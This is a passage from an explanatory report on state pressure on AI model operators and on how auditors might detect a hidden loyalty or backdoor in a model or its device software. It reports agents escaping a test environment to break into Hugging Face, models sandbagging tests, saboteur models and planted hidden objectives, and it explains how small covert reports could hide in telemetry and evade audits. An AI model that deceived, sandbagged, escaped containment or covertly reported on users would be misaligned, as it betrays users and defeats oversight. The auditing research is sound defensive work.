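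In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The government reportedly wanted to be able to obtain the backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain instead of weakening it, and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about state surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal rejected the Home Office's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

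In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, covering only British users. By these accounts, the change protected foreign users but left the dispute over British users' backups unresolved. The government does not confirm or deny individual notices.

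British users could tell that something had happened because Apple removed a setting. If a notice required an assistant's operator to keep more of each conversation, the assistant could work exactly as before, and users might see no sign of the change.

No public judgment has decided whether a notice could oblige an operator to have the assistant question its user. The Act lets the government require a company to remove encryption that the company itself applied, but writing a new instruction for an assistant is a different kind of help.

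In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write a special version of its operating system so that the FBI could guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to build a tool that undermined its customers' security. The FBI then found another way into the phone and withdrew its request, so no higher court ruled on the order.

### Demands for stored data

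The operator has often already stored what the authorities want, so they don't need a new capability. A court can order the operator to hand over a user's conversations, search queries or location. Collecting these records does not by itself make the state the assistant's principal, since the assistant does nothing differently. But the police may be able to obtain everything the assistant sends to its operator's servers.

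How much data a government can get from an operator depends on how the operator's service is designed. If Private Cloud Compute works as Apple describes, it does not store the content of requests, so Apple cannot hand that content over. Google can hand over Gemini conversations while they remain in the user's history.

A court can override a company's promise to delete data, so a user's deletion may not be final. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted evidence for a private copyright lawsuit. The order to preserve new conversations ended that September.

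Many companies notify users of a government demand unless a court forbids it. In December 2023, US senator Ron Wyden revealed that governments had been asking Apple and Google for records of push notifications. Apple said the US government had prohibited it from sharing any information about these requests, but that it could now describe them in its transparency reports because Wyden had made them public.

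### When a chatbot company calls the police

A company can also pass information to the police without an order. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may refer the case to the police. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. In September it said that if a user under 18 was thinking of suicide, it would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and the danger was imminent.

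OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police came under pressure after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content, but had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. After the attack, it told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible and would have reported the account under the new rules.

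Supporters of referrals can reasonably argue that a company should not stay silent when its staff have read what may be plans for a killing. But people also write violent fiction, vent anger and describe intrusive thoughts, so a looser threshold for referrals will produce more police visits to people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some people in distress may also stop confiding in the chatbot.

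US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. If the government compelled a company to search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence. The government therefore has a reason to keep scanning voluntary, which leaves operators to decide how much to scan.

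These rules depend on the operator being able to see the conversation. Suppose Ben types a threat into an assistant whose model runs only on his phone. The threat never reaches a reviewer, so nobody at the operator can judge it or call the police. To extend its referral policy to that conversation, the operator would have to add a detector and a reporting channel to the phone. That would be client-side scanning, with a classifier looking for threats, which are much vaguer targets than known images.

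The maker of an operating system could add both in an update. Such a rule would be much harder to apply to an open-weight model that Ben downloaded and ran with his own software, because no company would control the whole system. A government could order the model's developer to train it to report threats, but the model would still need software that could send the report, and Ben could choose software that couldn't.

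With an assistant that sends only some requests to a server, a referral policy might cover one question and miss the next.

### Preinstalled apps in India and Russia

On 28 November 2025, India's telecoms ministry ordered phone makers to install Sanchar Saathi, a state app for reporting fraud and blocking stolen phones, on all new phones within 90 days. The order also required them to add the app to existing phones through updates and to ensure that users could not disable its functions. Opposition politicians and privacy groups protested, and the press reported that Apple would not comply. The government withdrew the order on 3 December, saying that many people were already downloading the app.

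Since September 2025, Russia has required phones sold there to come preinstalled with Max, a messaging app from the Russian company VK. Max lacks end-to-end encryption by default, and critics fear that the security services can read its messages. Although the app is visible on the phone, users cannot see who reads their messages on its servers. Russia has also restricted Max's foreign competitors, beginning with calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025.

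A preinstalled assistant that could read the screen would have access to other apps as well, whereas a preinstalled messenger has access mainly to what people write in it. A state that could dictate the choice of assistant would not need to persuade Apple or Google to change their own assistants.

### Do mandates keep growing?

Opponents of scanning often make a slippery-slope argument. Fazi, for example, calls scanning a permanent infrastructure that is "ripe for function creep". The argument has three premises:

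1. Once a system for examining private content exists, a new use costs little.
2. Governments will find new uses that they want.
3. Nothing will reliably stop them.

The first premise holds for software, especially for an assistant that accepts any question put into words. The history of earlier measures is a better test of the other two premises.

| Measure | What happened to it | What drove or stopped the change |
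|---|---|---|
| BT's blocking of child abuse websites in Britain, from 2004 | Widened: in 2011 a court ordered BT to use the same system against a site that infringed film copyrights | The system already existed, and the court considered the extra cost modest |
| EU exemption for voluntary scanning, from 2021 | Prolonged to 2028, with encrypted messages expressly excluded | The institutions could not agree on a permanent law |
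| Russia's list of compulsory apps, from 2021 | Widened to include Max in 2025 | No institution was able to stop it |
| EU plan to scan encrypted messages, 2022 | Rejected | Parliament, then enough governments in the Council |
| EU "search plans", September 2026 | Refused, though similar ideas have returned | Parliament's negotiators |
| British notice to Apple, 2025 | Reportedly narrowed from all users to British ones | US pressure and Apple's resistance |
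| India's order on Sanchar Saathi, 2025 | Withdrawn within a week | Public protest and the prospect of Apple's refusal |
| China's order to install Green Dam on new PCs, 2009 | Postponed just before the deadline, though schools kept the software | Protests by users, PC makers and the US government |
| US order that Apple help to unlock an iPhone, 2016 | Withdrawn | The FBI found another way in |

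The BT case supports the argument most clearly. A system that BT had built against child abuse became a tool for copyright owners within seven years, and its existence made the new order easier to justify. The EU exemption supports only a weaker version of the argument, because the temporary measure has proved hard to end but its scope has not simply grown.

The other cases are evidence against the third premise as a general rule. Governments have retreated several times, even in China. They retreated when the demand was public and someone had the power to refuse it, such as a parliament, a foreign government or a company that could threaten to withhold a product. Where those checks were weak, as in Russia, the mandate grew.

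The table lists well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so the number in each group is weak evidence of how common that kind of case is. Secret orders are especially likely to be missing. The public learned of the notice to Apple through a leak, and if another company had quietly complied with a similar notice, the case would not be in the table.

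## Finding a hidden loyalty in the model

When no leak exposes a secret arrangement, someone has to look for signs of it in the assistant itself, such as in its model. If someone has trained a secret loyalty into the model, an auditor might detect it by examining the weights, finding a prompt that triggers it, or coming across the training examples that produced it.

### Who can examine what

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. Auditors can also use techniques that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, such as writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue, or having it write the user's next message. A model that has learned to conceal something when answering as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

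A white-box audit also uses the weights and the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. People can't read these numbers directly, so auditors often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable subject, such as chemistry or voting.

An auditor with the training data can search it for examples that would teach the model to favour someone.

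| | Black-box audit | White-box audit | Inspection of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, by hand and on a small scale | Only with an open-weight model and some expertise | Only if the developer has published the data |
| Outside researcher | Yes, within the operator's usage limits | With an open-weight model, or with the operator's permission | Only if the developer publishes or shares the data |
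| Operator | Yes | Yes, if it has the weights | Yes for a model it trained itself, otherwise only with the supplier's help |

The operator usually has the best access to the model. This helps if a rogue employee or a foreign state has tampered with the model, because the operator then wants to find the loyalty. But an operator that planted the loyalty itself would be unlikely to publish the results of its own audit, so users would depend on outside researchers, whose access the operator largely controls.

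Outside investigators' access can be very limited. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

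Outsiders may not need complete access, though. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to distinguish lies from honest answers in four language models, and varied how much of each model the detectors could see. Access to a single layer of activations produced most of the improvement, and deeper access added little. An operator worried about its trade secrets could therefore make some audits much better by sharing only a small part of the model's internal activity. However, the researchers trained the detectors on labelled examples of lies, and an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty has no examples of it.

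### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a planted objective and asked them to investigate it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training and can have biases that no human shares. The planted objective was to exploit these biases and conceal that the model was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong and film recommendations to unrelated answers.

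Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and prompted the model in unusual ways. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find it. Goyal and colleagues cite this contrast in their discussion of access.

Black-box methods picked up some traces. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that having the original model write the user's messages revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the version they built. A sparse autoencoder gave them a better lead, a feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, though it also responded to chemistry and other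 technical subjects. They did not run an auditing game, so they were unsure whether this feature would have helped a team find the objective.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone won 13% of the time, and many agents pooling their findings won 42% of the time. The most useful tools were again those that examined the model's internals or searched its training data. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so these rates may be too high.

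The game shows that people with full access can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal. But this objective affected answers on many subjects, from recipes to the populations of countries. An assistant that acted on a hidden loyalty only when a document named a certain ministry would give auditors far less evidence. The teams also didn't have to distinguish the model from others that had no hidden objective.

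### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute gave auditors five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits. The auditors had the weights, but they classified only one of the five models correctly and suspected all three harmless ones. Once they were allowed to train the models further, they got two right, still below the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

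Hiding an ability is different from serving a hidden principal, and one game with five models can't establish a general success rate. But anyone auditing a real assistant would face the same difficulty, because every large model has quirks that nobody can fully explain, and very few of them are signs of a hidden loyalty.

Anthropic did better when it tested the audit it runs before releasing its models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that did not. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly.

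The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to do harm, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured it. The human found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. None of the models had learned to hide what it was doing, so the test provides little evidence of how well the audit would detect a loyalty designed to escape notice.

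### A benchmark of 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it usually doesn't admit to. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

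| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful additions are all black-box methods in which a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent wrote these prompts itself, the methods brought almost no improvement over chat. The last row is a white-box method, which made results worse because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

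One planted behaviour resembles that of an assistant that singles out certain people. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

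These results seem to conflict with the Anthropic game, in which only the teams with access to the model's internals succeeded. Much of the difference probably comes from the benchmark's investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often ignored useful evidence or failed to interpret it. It also had no tool for searching the training data. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models being audited. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51% for the easiest group to 22% for the hardest. Access to the weights is therefore of limited use to an auditor who lacks the skill to interpret them.

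### Scanners for altered open-weight models

An operator that builds an assistant on somebody else's open-weight model may want a quick check for tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. It relies on three signs:

- An altered model tends to repeat fragments of the examples that taught it the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
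- The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and the model's answer becomes unusually predictable.
- Incomplete or misspelled versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 altered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

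The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only through its servers. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. An assistant that added the same mark to the phone's usage data whenever it read a certain name would nearly fit that description. A model that judged what would interest its principal would be much harder to catch.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found another weakness in Microsoft's scanner, which starts from evidence that a model has memorised the examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they report only weak evidence of this in a model they had altered themselves.

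Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then give both models a wider range of prompts and see where the activations still differ. The activations nearly match on everyday subjects but diverge close to the trigger, because the public model never learned the hidden behaviour.

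The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by how far the models diverged. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight models with planted triggers, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A person would still have to read the top groups and work out what they had in common. The researchers also made sure that a few groups came close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. If an auditor's collection didn't contain them, the ranking would be less helpful.

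In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, some techniques could flag altered models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Searches for the backdoor tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. A flag may be enough for an operator choosing between open-weight models, since it can pick another one. It is less useful to a user or journalist who wants to know whom an assistant has been serving.

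### What training data can reveal

A company that keeps good records of its training data can look for a loyalty before the model learns it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies keep records of everything that goes into a model, in a form that nobody can secretly alter. They could then filter out suspicious examples before training, and search the saved data later if the finished model behaved oddly. Without such records, an attacker can add examples that leave no trace for auditors to find except in the model.

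Even a complete record would not guarantee success, because examples that look harmless may be able to teach a model something harmful. Forethought suggests particular caution with data created partway through training, since an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor examples to it.

Outsiders can't tell whether the training data they receive is everything the company used, and an operator that had planted a loyalty would leave out the incriminating part. Some operators don't have all the data either. Apple can inspect the data it used to refine Google's Gemini for Siri AI, but it would need Google's help to inspect the rest.

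### The search for a rare trigger

If an auditor tests the model with *n* randomly chosen prompts, the chance of triggering a hidden behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of prompts that trigger it. If one prompt in a million triggers the behaviour, 100,000 tests have about a 10% chance of triggering it.

| Share of prompts that trigger the behaviour | Chance that 100,000 tests trigger it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
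|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 3 billion |

A behaviour that rare could still be useful to a hidden principal. If a million people each made ten requests a day, a model that reported on one request in a million would send ten reports a day.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise the behaviour when they see it. Someone who noticed only one instance in five would have about a 2% chance of finding it in 100,000 tests. A slightly slanted summary or an extra mark in the usage data would be easy to miss.

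*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, the trainer of a classifier can plant behaviour that no efficient black-box test will find. Under further cryptographic assumptions, the same holds for some simple networks even when the auditor has the weights. These results rule out a test guaranteed to work on every model, but most attackers will not achieve what is possible in theory, and the scanners do catch many planted behaviours.

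### Why defence may be easier than this suggests

Real auditors choose their prompts deliberately. They can start with the parties who might want an assistant that secretly reports to them and would be able to plant one. For a widely used assistant, these are mainly governments, intelligence agencies and senior or technical staff at the company that trained the model.

Suppose the auditors list 2,000 candidates and write 50 tests for each, making 100,000 tests in all. If each test for the right candidate has only a 5% chance of triggering the loyalty, the 50 tests for that candidate have a 92% chance of triggering it at least once. Random testing with the same number of prompts had about a 10% chance.

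Testing the model with each candidate works only if tests about the right one trigger the loyalty and the auditor notices. In January 2026, Forethought judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, though this might change as models became better at keeping secrets. Lamerton and Roger's results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* are less encouraging. Black-box audits did better when the auditor knew whom a narrow loyalty served, but the detection rate remained low overall.

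If a model only passes on information, its training could have taught it to recognise targets without ever mentioning the principal who receives the information. The auditors would then do better to list likely targets, such as journalists, trade unions, opposition parties and religious minorities. That list is longer than a list of likely principals and varies from country to country, but it is still much shorter than the list of all possible prompts.

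A backdoor may also respond to more inputs than its maker intended. Microsoft found that part of a trigger phrase was often enough to activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token was enough. An auditor who comes close to the trigger may therefore activate the backdoor by accident.

Auditors could also compare models from different companies, since someone who has tampered with one company's model has probably not tampered with all its competitors' models. They can give several models the same task and look more closely where one stands out. This is a good way to find slanted advice, but it is less suited to finding covert reporting, which might not change the visible answers. It could also miss a loyalty that two models inherited from a common source, as Siri AI and Gemini might have.

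Operators usually install the same model on many devices, so finding a hidden loyalty on one phone can expose the whole scheme. Investigators can then ask who had access to the training and look for the same pattern in other models. Even weak audits can be effective together if they are independent. If 20 groups each have a 10% chance of finding the loyalty, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. That chance would be much lower if they all used the same tests, because they would share the same blind spots.

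The prospect of exposure should deter a company that depends on its customers' trust. It will deter a foreign intelligence service less, because the operator can't dismiss the service's officers and may not be able to keep them out of its systems.

### When the model is clean

Suppose expert auditors have thoroughly examined the model on Ben's phone, and it has no secret loyalty. The operator can still use the surrounding software to query the model about whether Ben has been in contact with a journalist. The model would answer correctly, because it is designed to answer questions about Ben's messages. The auditors could not have found a trigger or suspicious training examples, because there were none.

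They could have tested whether the model refuses to report on its user. A firm refusal would offer some protection, but the operator could get around it with a request that looks innocent. The software might prompt the model for a list of everyone Ben wrote to that day, a list Ben himself might want, and then compare the names with a list of journalists without involving the model.

Microsoft similarly distinguishes between a model's weights and the code that runs them. Its scanner checks only the weights for tampering, and the company recommends ordinary malware scanning for the code. But a malware scanner might not flag an extra question in an assistant's instructions, especially if the question came from the maker of the operating system.

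An audit also covers only the version the auditors examined. Forethought warns that someone could replace a model after its audit or give it a different prompt, and suspects that leading AI companies cannot yet reliably prevent this. An assistant's operator can do either with a routine update. So Ben would also need to know which software his phone is running and what it sends.

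## Checking what the device runs and sends

An assistant that reports on its user must send the report over a network or store it on the device until someone collects it. Either can leave traces, even when the model contains nothing for an auditor to find. Investigators can watch the device's traffic, examine its programs and files, or use cryptography to determine which software is running.

| Method | What it can establish | Who can use it | What it leaves open |
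|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | Which servers the device contacts, when, and how much it sends | Anyone who controls the network, though reading the content takes expertise | What encrypted data contains, and what the device is keeping to send later |
| Examining installed software | Which programs and files are on one device | Skilled researchers with enough access | Later updates, and instructions that arrive from a server |
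| Reproducible builds | That a program comes from particular source code | Anyone able to rebuild it | Whether the source code hides something harmful |
| Binary transparency | That a version is on the public record | Anyone who checks the log | What that version does |
| Remote attestation | Which software a machine is running | Whoever receives the signed statement | What the software does, and whether the hardware maker is honest |

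### The size of a report

Suppose an operator wants to know which of 1,000 watched topics appeared on someone's phone each day. One bit per topic is enough, so the daily report takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about as much as a sentence of plain text. If only three topics appeared, the assistant could instead send their numbers, at ten bits each, and the report would fit in four bytes.

Telemetry, the technical data that a device routinely sends its maker, is far larger than a 125-byte report. In measurements published in 2021, an idle iPhone sent about 52 kilobytes every 12 hours and an idle Google Pixel sent about 1 megabyte. One such report would increase the iPhone's daily total by 0.12% and the Pixel's by 0.006%. Google called the findings "off by an order of magnitude", Sharma reports in *Google is taking far more data from your Android devices*. Even if the Pixel sent a tenth as much,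 the report would add only 0.06%.

The assistant could also send reports without opening a suspicious new connection. Telemetry often includes random identifiers, and an encrypted report looks random too, so it could take the place of one. A 16-byte identifier has room for a dozen ten-bit topic numbers. Anyone who intercepted it would see an identifier that changed every day, which a privacy-conscious designer would also choose.

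### Watching the traffic

A home router can show which servers a phone contacts and how much data it sends, but encryption hides the content. Software also sends a lot of data when nobody is using it. *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) reports that Chrome and Firefox both transferred data during an idle hour. Gmail also transferred data while idle, but Proton Mail, a competitor that advertises its privacy, did not. Some programs can evidently work without background traffic, but such traffic is so common that its presence is little evidence of surveillance.

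To read the content of a phone's encrypted traffic, researchers route it through a machine that decrypts it. The phone has to trust that machine, and built-in services often reject it. In *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) solved this by using a jailbroken iPhone 8, one without Apple's usual restrictions, but that phone is too old to run Siri AI.

Even after decryption, the messages consisted of numbered fields without names. Leith asked two AI models to work out the formats from Apple's code. Claude got 14% of the 7,788 fields wrong and Codex 25%, and the mistakes were hard to spot because the results were internally consistent. Leith then had Claude write a program to extract the formats and tested it on examples with known answers. This approach worked, so AI can reduce the work such investigations require if somebody can check its output.

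The decoded messages did not directly identify the user or the phone, but the usage data carried session identifiers that lasted at least 106 days, long enough to link a phone's records over months. With location services off, the phone still sent the hardware address of its Wi-Fi access point. If Apple knows where that access point is, it can locate the phone to within tens of metres. Apple's documentation mentioned neither practice.

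The formats that appeared in Leith's recordings have 7,407 fields, but the recordings contained only 806 of them. A field that the phone filled in only when a certain name came up could therefore go unnoticed for years.

Finding no unexplained network traffic is only weak evidence that an assistant isn't reporting on its users. One captured upload can disprove a promise that data never leaves the device, but no amount of monitoring can prove that the promise is true. Suppose investigators think there is a 1% chance that an assistant secretly reports on its users, and that a week of monitoring would turn up unexplained traffic from 10% of assistants that do and 1% of those that don't. If the investigators find no such traffic, their estimate falls only to 0.91%. If they do find some, it rises to about 9%, and they have a destination and a message format to examine. The traffic would be strong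 evidence that the operator's description is incomplete, though they would still have to find out what it was for.

### Examining the software

Researchers can also copy a device's programs and take them apart, as outsiders did when they extracted NeuralHash. Unlike traffic monitoring, this can reveal a reporting function that has never run.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) investigated how Apple's devices decide when to use its servers in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They worked on a Mac with its security protections switched off, then confirmed their findings on a special iPhone that Apple supplies to approved researchers. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting ran on the Mac, while summarising a text or drafting a quick reply to an email used the servers.

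Inspecting compiled programs is slow because they are hard to read, and Apple removes the internal names that would help. Each inspection covers only one version on one device. A spying assistant might also contain no recognisable spying code. An assistant may need to fetch instructions from a server and send back results for ordinary reasons, and the operator could use the same functions to ask it about the user.

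### What outsiders have found

In 2024, before Microsoft released Recall, security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that the first version kept the text from its snapshots in an unencrypted database that other software running under the user's account could read. Another security researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted the database's contents.

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search became widely known when the developer Jeff Johnson found a new setting for it in Photos, already switched on. The phone picks out part of a photo that may show a landmark, converts it to numbers, encrypts them and sends them to Apple. Apple's servers compare the encrypted numbers with an index of landmarks using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. Apple had described the technique in a research article but had not asked users before turning the feature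 on.

Android users similarly found an app called SafetyCore on their phones that they had not asked for. It classifies content on the device, for instance so that Google Messages can blur nude images. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, said the app did not report anything to Google or anyone else, but criticised Google for not publishing the code.

In June 2025, researchers from IMDEA Networks in Spain and two other institutions revealed that Android apps from Meta and the Russian company Yandex were listening on the phone's internal network for messages from tracking code on websites. This let the companies connect people's browsing with their identities, even in private mode. Meta stopped around the time the researchers went public.

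| Case | Time from release to discovery | Was it surveillance? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall's database | Discovered before release, within two weeks of the announcement | Nobody found that Microsoft received the data, but intruders could have used it to spy |
| Enhanced Visual Search | About three months | No, if Apple's encryption works as described |
| SafetyCore | A few months before it drew wide attention | No, since nobody found a reporting channel |
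| Meta's and Yandex's tracking | About nine months for Meta, eight years for Yandex | Yes, for commercial purposes |
| Apple's Wi-Fi data with location off | Four years after iOS 16 came out | Undisclosed collection of data that can reveal location, with no evidence that Apple used it to watch individuals |

Some of the same IMDEA researchers later examined nine AI chat services on the web and on phones. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, found that several sent conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies, often with identifiers that could connect them to a user. Some services also let anyone with the link to a conversation open it, so a tracking company that received the link could read the whole exchange. This commercial tracking exposed private conversations, but it did not require an assistant to answer secret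 questions about its user.

Outsiders quickly noticed a new app, setting or database but took much longer to notice hidden communication. These are only the cases that someone discovered, so we can't infer from them how many others exist. The alarm over SafetyCore arose instead because Google had installed an apparently harmless tool with so little explanation that users could not tell it from a scanner.

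### Published code, public logs and signed statements

An operator can make checking easier by publishing its source code and making its builds reproducible. Anyone who compiles the code in the prescribed way then gets the same program, bit for bit, as the one the operator distributes. Signal offers this for its Android app. Apple, Google and Microsoft do not publish the full source code of their built-in assistants, so outsiders cannot check them this way.

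In binary transparency, which doesn't require source code, the operator enters a cryptographic hash of each release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Such logs usually combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results the same way until a single value remains. Altering an old entry would change that value, and anyone who had saved it would notice. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare what they see.

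Google has kept a log of system images for its Pixel phones since 2023. The Gemini app receives separate updates, so a log entry does not identify the assistant's version.

For remote attestation, a machine needs a chip with a private signing key. As the machine starts, it records a hash of each piece of software it loads. Another machine sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the recorded hashes. The random number prevents the first machine from reusing an old signed response. The other machine uses a certificate from the chip's manufacturer to check the signature.

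The techniques work best together. Attestation identifies the version that is running, a public log lets outsiders find that version, and a reproducible build connects it to source code, which somebody still has to read.

### Private Cloud Compute, step by step

Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests, is the most developed attempt to let users' devices check a server before trusting it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and the account by Dittmar and colleagues describe the process:

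1. The phone decides that a request needs a larger model than it can run itself.
2. It uses a token to show that it may use the service. Apple signs these tokens without seeing them, so it should not be able to connect a token with the device that received it.
3. Apple's system offers the phone a set of servers. It doesn't know who the user is, so it can't steer a chosen person to a compromised server.
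4. The phone checks each server's signed statement and looks for the software in Apple's public log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
5. A relay run by another company forwards the request. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple's servers receive the request without the address.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging. When it restarts, it discards the key to its storage, so nothing there remains readable.

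Apple also publishes the server software and a tool for running it on a Mac. It promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates come out, if that is sooner. Phones may therefore accept a version for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. The log entry is permanent, though, so Apple would risk being exposed later if the version were malicious.

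Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices broadly follow the published protocol. But the researchers could use a supposedly single-use token two to five times, and the servers accepted one kind of token with an invalid signature. Apple's published source code checks that signature, but the live service apparently did not. Since the builds are not reproducible, outsiders can't confirm that the published source matches the software on the servers.

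Neither flaw exposed anyone's requests. A third weakness could let someone link requests from the same device, although Apple limits this by giving all the necessary data only to the server that handles the request. After the researchers reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and its checks unchanged.

The system also depends on Apple's honesty about its own hardware. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee users. If Apple certified a key that it held outside a genuine server, a phone would accept statements signed with that key.

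In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component there that could leak user data if compromised has its software attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. That should make a false attestation harder to produce, though users now have to trust more companies' hardware. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. It said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

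In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) raise the more basic objection that attestation identifies a program without showing how it behaves. They built a small imitation of Apple Reference Image, a service that uses Private Cloud Compute to certify that photos are genuine. One of their two programs processed each photo and kept nothing. The other also kept about 48 kilobytes of the kind of data that models produce during training, which the researchers could use to reconstruct the program's 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly. Both programs passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photos.

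Husain and Nguyen had approved both programs for their own log, and they did not reproduce Apple's real servers, which restrict what a program can store and send. They found no evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photos. But their result shows that a phone's automatic check cannot replace people who read the approved software. In the real system, those people would have a published program to examine, and if it kept training data, they could find the code that did so.

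### Why the assistant on the phone is harder to check

Apple argues that its devices are already easier to verify than servers because users control them and researchers can inspect the hardware and software. Researchers have found a good deal this way, but owning a phone does not let someone check it in anything like the way the phone checks a server.

With Private Cloud Compute, the phone checks the server before sending it any data. On the phone itself, whoever controls the operating system would supply both the assistant and the software that checks it. A separate device could do the checking, but phones usually provide attestation to companies such as banks rather than to the phone's owner.

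A server can also follow a simple rule of deleting everything after answering. An assistant can't do this if it has to remember earlier conversations and search last year's messages. It also has to contact other services to book a table or send an email. So an inspector could not treat stored data or outgoing messages alone as signs of wrongdoing, and would have to judge what each was for.

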